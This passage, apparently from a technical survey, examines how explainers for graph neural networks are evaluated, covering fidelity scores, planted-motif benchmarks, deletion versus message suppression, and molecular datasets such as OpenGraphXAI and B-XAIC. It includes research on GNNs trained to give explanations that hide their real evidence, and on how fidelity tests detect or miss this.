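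Using the benchmark's generator to edit graphs avoids the objection when a mask matches the motif exactly. Attaching the house to a new base tests sufficiency, and replacing the house with a cycle tests necessity. Both edits produce graphs like those in training. But an explainer may return three house edges and two base edges, and the generator has no natural replacement for that combination.

### Retraining on the damaged graphs

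GInX-Eval makes the damaged graphs familiar by training on them. The researcher removes the highest-scoring 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the damaged training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test graphs. The researcher then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score for a removed fraction $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy}(t),$$

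so a high value means that the removed edges carried information the network could not recover from the rest.

Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, where one class has house motifs and the other has grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three reference masks, including the inverted mask, which removes the base first. This supports the objection, because the base edges should not matter. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of the edges were removed using the true mask, began to fall after 20% using the random mask, and did not fall using the inverted mask.

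On most of the datasets, though, the random mask did about as much damage as the true one. In BA-2Motifs, eight edges removed at random from a 26-edge house graph include at least one of the six house edges in about 92% of cases. If one missing edge is enough to make the class unrecognizable, a mask that covers the whole motif and a mask that includes only part of it will score about the same.

The paper's comparison of explainers contradicts the studies in which gradient methods did at least as well as GNNExplainer. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion (which removes parts of the input in turn) did worse than random masks, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer were competitive with the true mask. The paper describes PGExplainer as no better than random in one place, but as performing well on the GInX score in another.

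A second score, EdgeRank, tests whether the most informative edges come first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big).$$

The factor $1-t$ weights early losses of accuracy more heavily. Gradient methods and Occlusion also did badly on this score, and PGExplainer scored low on every dataset except BA-HouseGrid.

Fine-tuning solves one problem but creates another, because the researcher then scores a different network from the one the explainer explained. For example, a network might use only the base on Spurious-Motif at a bias of 0.9 and be right 90% of the time. If the researcher removes the motifs, the fine-tuned network can still use the base and stay at 90%. If the researcher removes the bases instead, the network can learn to recognise the motifs during fine-tuning and reach 100%. GInX-Eval would then rate the motif as more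 informative than the base, although the original network ignored the motif.

Amara and colleagues recommend using their procedure to validate a benchmark's ground truth. It can validate the first premise of the planted-motif test, that the motif carries the information about the label, but it cannot show that the network being tested uses that information.

### Deleting only some of the edges

Robust Fidelity leaves the network unchanged and deletes fewer edges at a time. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the sufficiency version repeatedly deletes a random subset of the unmarked edges, and the necessity version does the same with the marked ones. The resulting graphs should be closer to the training data than an isolated house motif is. F-Fidelity, a later method from several of the same researchers, also adapts the evaluation. Di Mauro and colleagues group the two as methods that randomise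 the evaluation or fine-tune the network.

Like Fid+, random deletion fails to penalize irrelevant edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that neither necessity score depends on how many of them the explanation contains. Suppose that, for the motif-edge network, one mask marks the six house edges and another marks the same six plus six base edges. If the researcher deletes each marked edge with a probability of one half, the prediction changes whenever at least one house edge is deleted, which happens 98% of the time for both masks.

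Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of marked edges, proportional to the average graph size in the dataset. Deleting one edge always changes the motif-edge network's prediction for the first mask, but only half the time for the padded mask.

They tested this on Motif2, a planted-motif dataset from GOOD, with explanations from the self-explainable network GSAT. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of the graph to the top 90%, the necessity version of Robust Fidelity rose only from 18 to 21 on a scale of 100, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34. A researcher therefore could not tell from Robust Fidelity that an explanation covers most of the base as well as the house.

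Padding is one example of a wider problem, which is that the scores answer different questions. Azzolin and colleagues write them all in one format. For sufficiency, it is

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim P_R}\big[\,d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\; p(\cdot \mid G')\big)\big],$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $P_R$ is a distribution over altered graphs that still contain $R$. Fid− always deletes everything outside $R$, whereas Robust Fidelity deletes random parts of it. Necessity has the same form, except that the altered graphs keep everything outside $R$. Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing the distribution can change the score by as much as the full range of $d$, depending on the network and the graph.

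Their experiment on Motif2 shows a milder version. They ranked three networks with built-in explanations, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, by how sufficient those explanations were. When they swapped the unmarked part for that of another graph and also removed random edges, LECI scored 81, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65. When they only deleted a fixed number of unmarked edges, GSAT moved ahead of LECI, 84 to 82. On graphs from a different distribution, CIGA went from first to second. The differences between the leaders are within the reported standard deviations, so the proof is better evidence than the changed rankings. Still, a reader can't interpret "high fidelity" without knowing how the researcher altered the graphs.

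### Do fidelity and motif scores rank explainers alike?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They count changed predictions instead of changes in probability. If $\hat y(G)$ is the predicted class and there are $N$ explanations, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

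$$\text{PN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{G} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(G \setminus R) \neq \hat y(G)\big], \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{G} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(R) = \hat y(G)\big].$$

The harmonic mean $F_{NS} = 2\,\text{PN}\,\text{PS}/(\text{PN}+\text{PS})$ combines the two scores. $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures agreement with the ground truth. The table gives $F_{NS}$ and $F_1$ in percent for four explainers. The third dataset contains 2,301 molecules, selected so that one chemical group fully determines the label.

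| Explainer | BA-Shapes, $F_1$ | BA-Shapes, $F_{NS}$ | Tree-Cycles, $F_1$ | Tree-Cycles, $F_{NS}$ | Molecules, $F_1$ | Molecules, $F_{NS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.61 | 72.07 | 75.69 | 90.08 | 72.56 | 98.70 |
| GNNExplainer | 60.08 | 55.91 | 68.06 | 74.78 | 68.85 | 82.67 |
| Gem | 64.16 | 56.45 | 57.23 | 46.02 | 54.68 | 79.58 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.79 | 53.18 | 59.10 | 48.42 | 47.39 | 13.88 |

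The two scores rank the explainers in the same order on each dataset, so Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, two measures of rank correlation, are both 1.00. When Tan and colleagues replaced $F_1$ with accuracy over edges, both coefficients stayed at 1.00 on Tree-Cycles, but τ fell to 0.66 and ρ to 0.79 on the other two datasets. Four explainers form only six pairs, so a single reversed pair is enough to produce a drop this large.

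A perfect match is also weaker evidence when there are only four explainers. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated scores would agree perfectly on one dataset about 4% of the time. Agreement on three datasets is much less likely by chance, but these aren't independent tests, because they all use the same explainers and the same network design (a three-layer GCN). One of the explainers, CF², is the paper's own method. It optimises approximations of necessity and sufficiency, so its first place on $F_{NS}$ is unsurprising.

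The combined score also obscures the fact that PN does not distinguish the explainers on Tree-Cycles. PN is 100% for all four, although their precision ranges from 57% to 87%, so their ranking on this dataset depends entirely on sufficiency. A network that follows the rule "two neighbours means cycle" would produce this result. Removing either of a cycle node's two edges leaves it looking like a leaf, so any mask that includes one of them passes the necessity test.

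The main limitation is that the correlations do not show how fidelity scores behave when a network relies on a shortcut, which is when a researcher most needs a second score. More datasets of the same kind would not fix this. The networks on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles had accuracies of about 98% and may well have relied on at least part of the motif. If so, a mask that covers the motif should do well on both scores. When a network relies on a shortcut, a working fidelity score should instead disagree with the motif score.

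The same weakness affects how researchers validate fidelity scores. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* says that they usually compare a score with ground-truth explanations or with a ranking of progressively randomized explanations. The paper includes Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity in this criticism. If researchers trust a score because it agrees with planted motifs, they can't use it as an independent check on planted motifs.

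### Explanations that conceal the evidence

The paper proposes a harder test, in which the explanations are known to be unfaithful. The test uses self-explainable networks, in which an extractor passes a subgraph to a classifier. The simplest dataset contains random graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled by which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which carry no information about the label.

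An extractor can still use the green and violet nodes as a code. It counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the green node if red is at least as common as blue and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to read the colour of the node it receives. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

The researchers trained three types of self-explainable network to behave like this, on this dataset and three others. They counted how often each fidelity score rejected the explanations, allowing up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. On the red and blue graphs, Fid− rejected 12% to 32% of the explanations, depending on the network, and the sufficiency version of Robust Fidelity rejected 0% to 11%. Robust Fidelity did much better on graphs made from images of digits, where it rejected 99%.

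Robust Fidelity and Fid− fail on the coloured graphs for different reasons. Robust Fidelity deletes edges, but this network counts nodes, so deleting edges does not change its prediction. With Fid−, if the researcher keeps only the green node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, and the network classifies a tie as "red". The prediction therefore stays the same, and the green node appears to be sufficient.

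The paper's own score, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph between the explanation and the full input, and takes the largest change:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \,\subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's output. Since trying all these graphs would take too long, the researchers test a sample. EST rejected 48% to 49% of the explanations on the coloured graphs, and about 65% with a larger sample. It has two weaknesses, both of which the paper acknowledges. An unfamiliar intermediate graph can make it reject a faithful explanation, and it does not notice irrelevant extra edges.

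Planted motifs can expose an explanation of this kind if it lies outside the motif, because it will then score low against the ground truth. The paper has one natural example, from the digit graphs, where the mask marks the digit. A network called SMGNN highlighted background pixels without any instruction to deceive. Its AUROC was 0.43, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT, trained on the same data, had an AUROC of 0.83 and a rejection rate of 2.4%.

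If an explanation lies on the motif, the planted-motif score cannot reveal whether the network also relies on something else. In one experiment, researchers coloured two corners of digit images so that the colour revealed the digit, then trained networks to mark the digit itself as the explanation. The explanations were highly plausible, but the networks still relied on attributes that the explanations left out.

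The same deception is possible with houses and cycles. On Spurious-Motif, an extractor could recognise the base family and always return the motif, scoring its edges 1.0, 0.95 or 0.9 depending on the class. The classifier could then read the class from the scores without recognising any shape. The AUROC would still be perfect, because every motif edge would rank above every base edge. Attaching the same motif to a base from another family would reveal this, because the prediction would follow the base.

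### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Removing an edge can mean two things, even when the network and mask are fixed. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

Suppose a node has three neighbours that each send the message 1, and the layer averages these messages to get 1. If the researcher deletes two of the edges, the layer averages the one remaining message and still gets 1. If the researcher instead sets those two messages to zero, the layer still divides by three and gets 1/3. The same edges can therefore look irrelevant in one test and important in the other.

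Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations have the same effect if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node representations. Adding a message of zero must leave the combined message unchanged, and the weight of each message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions, because it adds up its messages with equal weights. GCN breaks the second, since it weights the message from $u$ to $v$ by

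$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\, \tilde d_v}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, so deleting one edge changes the weights on others. GATv2, an attention network, also breaks it, because the attention weights at each node must sum to one.

Building an explainer's ranking also requires a choice between deletion and silencing, so the researchers built two rankings with Integrated Gradients, one based on each operation, and scored each ranking under both. They deleted or silenced edges from the top of the ranking down, up to half of them, and measured the change in the predicted class's raw output. The score is the area under the curve of that change. They trained ten networks at each of four depths for every combination of dataset and architecture.

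On all nine datasets, the two operations gave the same results for GIN up to rounding error. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations had networks good enough to analyse. In 10 of them, the difference between the two rankings depended significantly on which operation the researchers used for scoring. In nine, each ranking did better under the operation that had produced it.

Four of the 11 combinations use planted motifs, all with GCN. In this table, a row with two positive numbers means the winner changed.

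| Dataset | Lead of the deletion-based ranking, scored by deletion | Lead of the silencing-based ranking, scored by silencing |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 |
| BA-MultiShapes | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Spurious-Motif | 0.090 | 0.407 |
| Synth-Dist (distance between two houses) | −0.112 | 1.243 |

On Synth-Dist, the silencing-based ranking is ahead under both operations, but by very different amounts. BA-2Motifs is the exception among the 11 because its overall interaction, the sum of the two leads, is not clearly different from zero. This is an average over models of different depths, and the interaction goes from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four. When the researchers removed both directions of an edge together instead of treating them separately, BA-2Motifs showed the effect too, so all 11 did.

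The choice between silencing and deletion also affects GNNExplainer's scores. PyTorch Geometric's version silences messages while it learns its mask. On BA-2Motifs with GCN, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored 0.363 higher under silencing than under deletion when measured on the raw output, but 0.0285 lower when measured on the probability. A paper that reports only "fidelity after removing the top edges" omits details that can reverse such a comparison.

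Deletion shows what the network would do without a connection, and silencing shows how much the prediction depends on the message that connection carries. Neither operation is correct in general. Researchers who use GIN can ignore the distinction for edge deletion, but those who use GCN, the network in many planted-motif studies, should report both results or justify choosing one.

### Reading plausibility and fidelity together

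A motif score and a fidelity score can each be high or low. In this table, high fidelity means the explanation is necessary and sufficient under the operations the researcher tested.

| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| **High plausibility** | The network uses the motif and the explainer found it. Or the network is concealing other evidence in a way that the score misses. | The explainer marks the motif although the network uses a shortcut. Or the explainer is right, but the isolated motif confuses the network, a second copy of the motif makes the first unnecessary, or the class is the default. |
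| **Low plausibility** | The network uses a shortcut or only part of the motif, and the explainer reports it correctly. Or the mask is so large that it keeps nearly everything. | The explainer failed. Or the evidence is spread over too many edges for a small mask, or the damaged graphs are too unfamiliar. |

The two halves of fidelity, necessity and sufficiency, often narrow down the causes. If a motif mask on a house graph is necessary but not sufficient, the network may depend on something outside the house, as the edge counter does, or it may handle a house alone poorly. Attaching the house to new bases of different sizes, as in the earlier tests with edited graphs, distinguishes these cases. If the mask is sufficient but not necessary, the first things to check for are a second copy of the motif and a default class.

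A planted-motif test is most misleading when an explanation has low plausibility but high fidelity, because ranking by the motif score alone penalises an explainer for correctly finding the edges the model uses. Before crediting the explainer, a researcher should compare its mask with random masks of the same size under the same operation. On the edge counter, any six edges are as necessary as any other six, so a high Fid+ for six base edges would not be evidence of the explainer's quality.

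Low scores on both measures suggest a poor explainer but don't prove it, and the edge counter is again a counterexample. Any ten-edge mask for it fails the sufficiency test, and a mask drawn mostly from the base also scores badly against the motif, yet no other ten edges would have explained the network better. Running the explainer on the motif-edge network, which has a good six-edge explanation, would show whether the explainer can find one.

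## Whether the results carry over to real graphs

People want explanations for real graphs such as molecules, citation networks and records of payments, which have no planted motifs. A ranking of explainers on graphs with planted motifs is useful for real graphs only if the explainers that do well on the first also do well on the second. This is hard to check because most real graphs come without a known correct explanation to score against.

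### How real graphs differ from planted ones

Node features usually matter in real graphs, but they are uninformative in most planted benchmarks. Cora, a standard test graph, contains 2,708 scientific papers joined by citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. A network can often predict a paper's topic from these words alone.

A graph's label may also have several causes, as when a molecule contains two toxic groups, either of which would make it toxic. In other cases the evidence is spread over the whole graph. One standard model predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water by adding up a weight for each atom based on its type, so every atom contributes a little. Other rules depend on a count, such as "more than four rings", or on something that is missing.

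Designers can build all of these into artificial graphs, and some of the datasets described earlier include one or two of them. But real graphs also have no independent record of the right answer, and designers cannot imitate that. The online marketplace eBay, for example, labels transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. Its specialists know from experience that information about the user usually matters most, and that a payment method already used in a fraud is stronger evidence than other shared details. But nobody has marked which parts of the graph explain any particular transaction's label.

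### GraphFramEx and the reversed ranking

*GraphFramEx* sorts datasets with known explanations into three types by the source of the explanation. Type 1 contains the planted-motif benchmarks for node classification, where the explanation is the target node's neighbourhood and a search for the nearest nodes can find it. Type 2 contains the three tasks by Faber and colleagues (infection, communities and negative evidence). In type 3, the explanation comes from experiments, observation or human intuition, as in MUTAG and other chemical datasets.

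A table in *GraphFramEx* also lists the test accuracies that eight earlier papers published for the networks they explained. In seven of the papers, the accuracies range from 0.81 to 1.00. In the eighth, on an explainer called Zorro, they range from 0.48 to 0.79. Researchers have therefore compared explainers on networks of very different quality.

According to *GraphFramEx*, most papers that introduce an explainer rank the methods inconsistently on type 1 and real datasets. Its table lists the datasets and measures each paper used, but not how each paper ranked the explainers, so readers can't use it to check this claim. The experiment in *GraphFramEx* is better evidence. It applies twelve methods, including random scores and other simple baselines, to five planted datasets and ten real graphs, with 100 test nodes per dataset and five seeds.

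The main score on the planted graphs is $F_1$ against the motif. The real graphs have no marked answer, so the main score there combines the two fidelity scores. When the fidelity scores are computed by counting changed predictions, this combination equals the $F_{NS}$ of Tan and colleagues.

Personalized PageRank gave the most accurate explanations on the planted graphs but did not do well overall on the real ones. Saliency, which scores nodes by the size of the gradient, was among the least accurate methods on every planted dataset but ranked first on the real graphs.

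Several things changed at once between the two experiments. The planted graphs have constant features, so a feature gradient provides little information, while the real graphs have informative features. *GraphFramEx* partly attributes the reversal to meaningful features. On the planted graphs, the researchers explained only nodes inside motifs, which suits PageRank. They also used a different implementation of the GCN for each group of graphs.

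The networks were much less accurate on the real graphs, averaging about 0.61 over the ten graphs and only 0.286 on a graph of film actors with five classes. Saliency was the only method that could explain wrong predictions. *GraphFramEx* warns that mixing right and wrong predictions favours gradient methods, but its own overall ranking appears to mix them.

The score for real graphs also has problems. Papers in Cora have four neighbours on average, and the masks contain ten edges, so a mask can easily include all of a node's own edges. Removing them isolates the node. Ranking edges only by their distance from the target isolates it in this way, and was one of only three methods whose Fid+ exceeded 0.6 in any setting. Most methods also found nearly sufficient explanations, which is unsurprising if a paper's own words already predict its topic, because a mask over edges leaves those words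 in place.

The change of score can't fully explain PageRank's fall, because PageRank also came first on the planted graphs under the combined fidelity score. But PageRank doesn't use the neural network, so its fall is little evidence about whether explainers that do use it keep their order. The paper gives no rank correlation for those explainers.

The rankings of explanation methods also differ between real graphs. On eBay's graph of 289,000 nodes, GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected frauds, and methods that perturb the input generally beat gradient methods. If a ranking on citation networks doesn't predict the ranking on payments, then the failure of planted-motif tests to predict both is probably not due only to the planted motifs.

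### Molecules labelled by a known rule

A compromise is to keep real graphs but replace their labels. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) labels drug-like molecules by whether they contain certain chemical groups. In one task, the label depends on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. In another, it depends on whether the molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom), and the correct explanation marks the atoms of both. If a group occurs twice, marking either copy or both counts as correct.

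The choice of molecules makes it harder for a network to ignore part of the rule. For two groups, the dataset contains 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations: both groups, only the first, only the second, or neither. A network that detected only fluoride would wrongly accept every molecule with a fluoride but no carbonyl, so its accuracy would be 75%. The researchers scored explanations for the best tenth of their trained networks, all of which had a predictive performance above 95%, so these networks must have used information about both groups.

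This still leaves some doubt about which atoms the networks used. A network might recognise a benzene ring from a few of its bonds, or a carbonyl group from an atom that often appears next to it. Balancing the groups removes the correlation between them, but other correlations in the molecule database remain.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations for each combination of network architecture, explainer and task. CAM and Integrated Gradients gave the most accurate explanations overall. GCN was the easiest architecture to explain, and Longa and colleagues later found the same on planted motifs. With randomly initialised networks, the explanations were no better than chance on average, so the high scores depended on training.

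The study also included three planted benchmarks: BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Tree-Grid. For datasets that contain only structure, it recommends Grad-CAM instead of CAM or Integrated Gradients. This is better evidence that the ranking changes than the reversal in *GraphFramEx*, because the researchers used AUROC for both molecules and planted motifs. But the molecular tasks classify whole graphs and the planted ones classify nodes, so the source of the graphs isn't the only difference here either.

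The researchers also deliberately trained networks on a misleading correlation. The label depended on a group $P$. Half the training molecules contained neither $P$ nor a second group $Q$, and the other half contained $P$. The researchers gradually increased the share of molecules with $P$ that also contained $Q$. As that share grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with $P$ alone and better at those with both, which is direct evidence that they relied on $Q$.

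A good explainer should then start marking $Q$ as well as $P$. CAM and Integrated Gradients reflected this change best on GCN and on MPNN, an architecture whose messages also depend on the edges. But marking both may be wrong if $P$ and $Q$ always occur together in training, because the network could then use $Q$ alone and the mask would include too much. Testing the network on molecules with $Q$ but not $P$ would show whether it does.

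In one task, the evidence is spread across the molecule. The network predicts the oil-and-water value described earlier for 1,127 molecules, and a correct explanation should rank the atoms by their weights in the formula. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge that a network could predict the value another way, but they think this is unlikely because the networks are so accurate.

### Toxic groups named by chemists

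Mutagenicity datasets keep the original labels, which come from laboratory tests on bacteria. Chemists have identified groups of atoms that often make a compound mutagenic, and benchmark designers use these groups as the correct explanation. The labelling rule is only partly known, because the bacteria may also respond to features of a compound that chemists have not identified.

The lists also differ. Luo and colleagues marked NH₂ and NO₂. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, give only NO₂ as the explanation in MUTAG. The version that Fontanesi and colleagues describe also includes nitroso groups, azo groups and certain halogens. For the same molecule and network, an explainer that marks an azo group would be right under the longest list and wrong under the other two.

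Even a perfect list would not show what the network uses. Benzo[a]pyrene, a well-known mutagen in tobacco smoke, consists of fused carbon rings with hydrogen atoms attached and contains none of the groups just named. A network that has learned to associate fused rings with mutagenicity may rely on them even in a molecule that also has an NO₂ group. An explainer that correctly reports the network's reliance on the rings would then lose points.

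Some researchers select molecules so that the chosen groups fully determine the label, as Tan and colleagues did with their 2,301 molecules. The labelling rule then holds for every selected molecule, but the selection leaves out the exceptions needed to test whether the network can handle them.

### Patterns mined from real molecules

OpenGraphXAI, which Fontanesi and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes this kind of selection automatically, without a chemist. It uses WL colouring, in which a node's colour after $\ell$ rounds describes its surroundings up to $\ell$ steps away. The program colours every molecule in an existing dataset and looks for a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other. It then discards the exceptions, so that the colour appears in every remaining molecule of the one class and in none of the other. The mask marks every atom within $\ell$ bonds of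 an atom with that colour.

The method produced 15 benchmarks from 11 molecular datasets, each containing between 901 and 5,872 molecules. Five benchmarks have a pattern for each class, and the other ten have a pattern for only one class. The researchers also supply the colours for building more than 2,000 others. The patterns need not be chemically meaningful. The one in the paper's illustration is a chain of three carbon atoms.

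The molecules are real, but the pattern matches the label perfectly only because the program removed every molecule where it didn't. A network can also classify the molecules without detecting the full pattern. If a colour describes everything within three bonds of an atom, a distinctive part of those surroundings may be enough to separate the classes.

In one of the 15 datasets, called charlie, the network can't be recognising one of the patterns. The pattern for class 0 is a colour from round zero, which is a type of atom, and the pattern for class 1 is a colour from round three. The network the researchers selected has a single layer, so it can't identify surroundings three bonds deep, yet its test $F_1$ is 1.000. It can tell the classes apart by the atom type alone, because every molecule in class 0 contains that type and no molecule in class 1 does.

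The explanation scores fit this account. Integrated Gradients gets an AUROC of 1.000 on class 0, where the mask marks the special atoms. On class 1, no explainer scores above 0.599. A reader who didn't know the number of layers might conclude that the explainers had failed on a difficult pattern.

Fontanesi and colleagues compared four explainers on 15 datasets, using a GIN for each. CAM was best on 13. A Friedman test, which checks whether methods rank more consistently across datasets than expected by chance, gave a $p$-value below $10^{-7}$. The researchers estimate that a comparison would need at least seven datasets to reach $p<0.01$. Many of the planted-motif comparisons described earlier used fewer.

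A follow-up test found that CAM was significantly better than the other three methods, which did not differ significantly from random scores. The second result is misleading for Saliency, because the test uses only the methods' average ranks. Saliency's AUROC was below 0.25 for 12 of the 20 marked classes, and random scores would almost never produce AUROCs this low. On the dataset november, its AUROC was 0.018, which means it separated the pattern from the rest of the molecule almost perfectly but ranked the pattern last. This could be due to the network, the calculation or both.

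### Molecules in which nothing should stand out

B-XAIC has 50,000 molecules from a public database and seven tasks. In three of the tasks, a model must detect boron, phosphorus or any halogen. In two others, it must detect larger structures, either indole, which is a pair of fused rings, or any of a list of patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening. In the last two, it must determine whether a molecule has more than four rings, and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

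If a molecule has no boron, no atom in particular explains the answer "no boron". AUROC can't score such graphs, so Proszewska and colleagues check instead that no atom stands out. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the lower and upper quartiles of the explanation's scores, an atom is an outlier if its score lies outside the range

$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big].$$

An explanation gets 1 if there are no outliers and 0 otherwise. The researchers average this null score with the AUROC on molecules that do have marked atoms.

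The idea addresses a gap in planted-motif tests, but the rule is too easy to satisfy. A mask that gives every atom the same score gets 1 on the null graphs and 0.5 on the other graphs, for an average of 0.75, while the best explainer for the GIN averages 0.67 on atoms and 0.54 on bonds. Random scores between 0 and 1 would also get about 0.75. Their quartiles lie near 0.25 and 0.75, so a score would have to be below −0.5 or above 1.5 to count as an outlier.

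The rule can also be too strict. If an explainer gives most atoms exactly zero and one atom a millionth, both quartiles are zero and the rule counts that atom as an outlier. The two parts of the score are more informative separately. GNNExplainer gets a fairly good null score of 0.69 on atoms but an AUROC of only 0.54, while guided backpropagation gets 0.41 and 0.84.

The single-atom tasks nearly settle what the network uses. The GIN's $F_1$ for boron is 0.9996, and it is hard to see how it could score so high without detecting the boron atom. Replacing that atom with carbon and rerunning the network would be a simple check.

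The ring-counting task is different. For a molecule in one piece, with $|V|$ atoms and $|E|$ bonds, the usual count of rings is

$$r = |E| - |V| + 1.$$

The number of rings in a molecule is $|E|-|V|+1$, where $|E|$ is the number of bonds and $|V|$ is the number of atoms, leaving out hydrogen. A six-atom ring has six bonds, which gives 1, and indole has nine atoms and ten bonds, which gives 2. A molecule therefore has more than four rings exactly when $|E|-|V|$ is at least 4. A network can compute $|E|-|V|$ without recognising a ring by adding up $k_v/2 - 1$ over all atoms, where $k_v$ is the number of neighbours of atom $v$. An atom with three neighbours contributes ½, one with two contributes 0, and one at the end of a chain contributes −½.

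This is the same edge counter, applied to real molecules. B-XAIC marks the ring atoms, which make up about 64% of each molecule on average, although many of them contribute nothing to this sum. GIN reaches an $F_1$ of 0.996 on the task, but that score doesn't show whether it finds rings or uses the formula. The edits described earlier couldn't show this either, because the formula gives the right answer for every connected molecule. The labelling rule is known exactly, but it has more than one correct explanation.

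On the ring-size task, the network may have learned very little. Only 5.54% of molecules have a ring of more than six atoms. If the $F_1$ scores are averages weighted by class size, always answering "no" would score about 0.918. GIN scores 0.930, and three variants of a self-explainable network called ProtGNN score 0.916. Proszewska and colleagues write that GIN exceeds 98% on every task, but in their table it falls short of that for ring size and the false-alarm patterns. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the networks use the intended chemistry, and that a low score may be due to the network.

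The table below compares the explainers that OpenGraphXAI and B-XAIC have in common, along with CAM and the random baseline. All scores are AUROCs over atoms for a GIN. The OpenGraphXAI averages are over its 20 marked classes.

| Explainer | OpenGraphXAI, average | OpenGraphXAI, range | B-XAIC, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.85 | 0.60–1.00 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.41–1.00 | 0.72 |
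| GNNExplainer | 0.55 | 0.33–0.87 | 0.54 |
| Saliency | 0.31 | 0.02–0.92 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.43–0.53 | – |

GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients score about the same on both sets of molecules. Saliency scores far below chance on one set and higher than the other two methods on the other set, although the architecture and the kind of graph are the same. A method's rank can evidently change as much between two sets of molecules as between planted motifs and real graphs.

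### What each test gives up

None of these tests has all three features of an ideal test: realistic graphs, a known labelling rule, and a trained network whose evidence for its predictions is known.

| Test | Graphs | Labelling rule | What the network relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted motifs | artificial | known | unknown without further tests |
| Ten real graphs in *GraphFramEx* | real | unknown | unknown |
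| Molecules with balanced groups | real, but selected | known | partly known, since accurate networks need every group |
| Mutagenicity | real | partly known | unknown |
| OpenGraphXAI | real, but selected to fit a pattern | known within the selection | unknown, and not the marked pattern for one class of charlie |
| B-XAIC | real | known | almost certain for single atoms, unclear for rings |

Control over the data makes the labelling rule more certain at the cost of realism, but it does less for the last column.

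A researcher could fill the last column for any of these datasets by setting the network's weights by hand. For example, a network that outputs the number of boron atoms minus 0.5 classifies every molecule in the boron task correctly, and only the boron atoms add to its output. The researcher could then run explainers on this network with real molecules of every size and shape. But the test would no longer use a trained network, so it would leave out whatever makes trained networks hard to explain.

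### Does failure on an easy motif rule an explainer out?

One view is that planted motifs are a minimum test for explainers. A five-node house in a 25-node graph is about as simple as evidence gets, so an explainer that can't find it shouldn't be trusted to explain a molecule or a fraud. Passing the test proves much less. Fontanesi and colleagues think that planted datasets are too easy and lead people to overestimate explainers, which is a reason to distrust success on them but not failure. Proszewska and colleagues similarly argue that explainers struggle with simple patterns in molecules even though the networks are almost perfect.

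GNNExplainer's results give this view some support. Its edge scores were at chance on BA-2Motifs in the ten-seed rerun described earlier, and its atom scores are close to chance on both sets of molecules above. Saliency's results are the main evidence against it. Saliency did poorly on the planted graphs in *GraphFramEx*, but ruling it out for that reason would have discarded the method that did best on the ten real graphs and later got a good AUROC on B-XAIC.

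A planted motif is an easy test in that it is small and compact, but with constant features it is an odd test for a method that works through features. Such a method could fail this test and still work when the features matter. Treating the motif as an easy test also assumes that the network uses it, which is not guaranteed.

The opposing view is that scores on planted motifs, high or low, predict nothing about performance on real graphs. *GraphFramEx* comes close to this view, calling such evaluations poorly informative and recommending real data or the type 2 tasks instead. PageRank's fall and Saliency's rise support the view, as does the change from Grad-CAM to CAM and Integrated Gradients in the study by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues.

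The strong form of this view goes too far, though, because it would also imply that results on one real graph predict nothing about another. GNNExplainer came first on eBay's graph but not on the other ten, and Saliency's position changes completely between two sets of molecules. The rankings on real graphs without a marked answer also depend on fidelity scores, which favour methods that optimise something similar. GNNExplainer does this, which may have helped it on eBay's graph.

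At least one result carries over to real graphs. CAM did well on planted motifs in the 2024 studies by Fontanesi and colleagues, and it also did well on the balanced molecules and on OpenGraphXAI. This is probably because CAM does well when its scores add up to the network's output, which doesn't depend on the dataset. It did much worse with Longa and colleagues' GIN, whose output the scores don't add up to.

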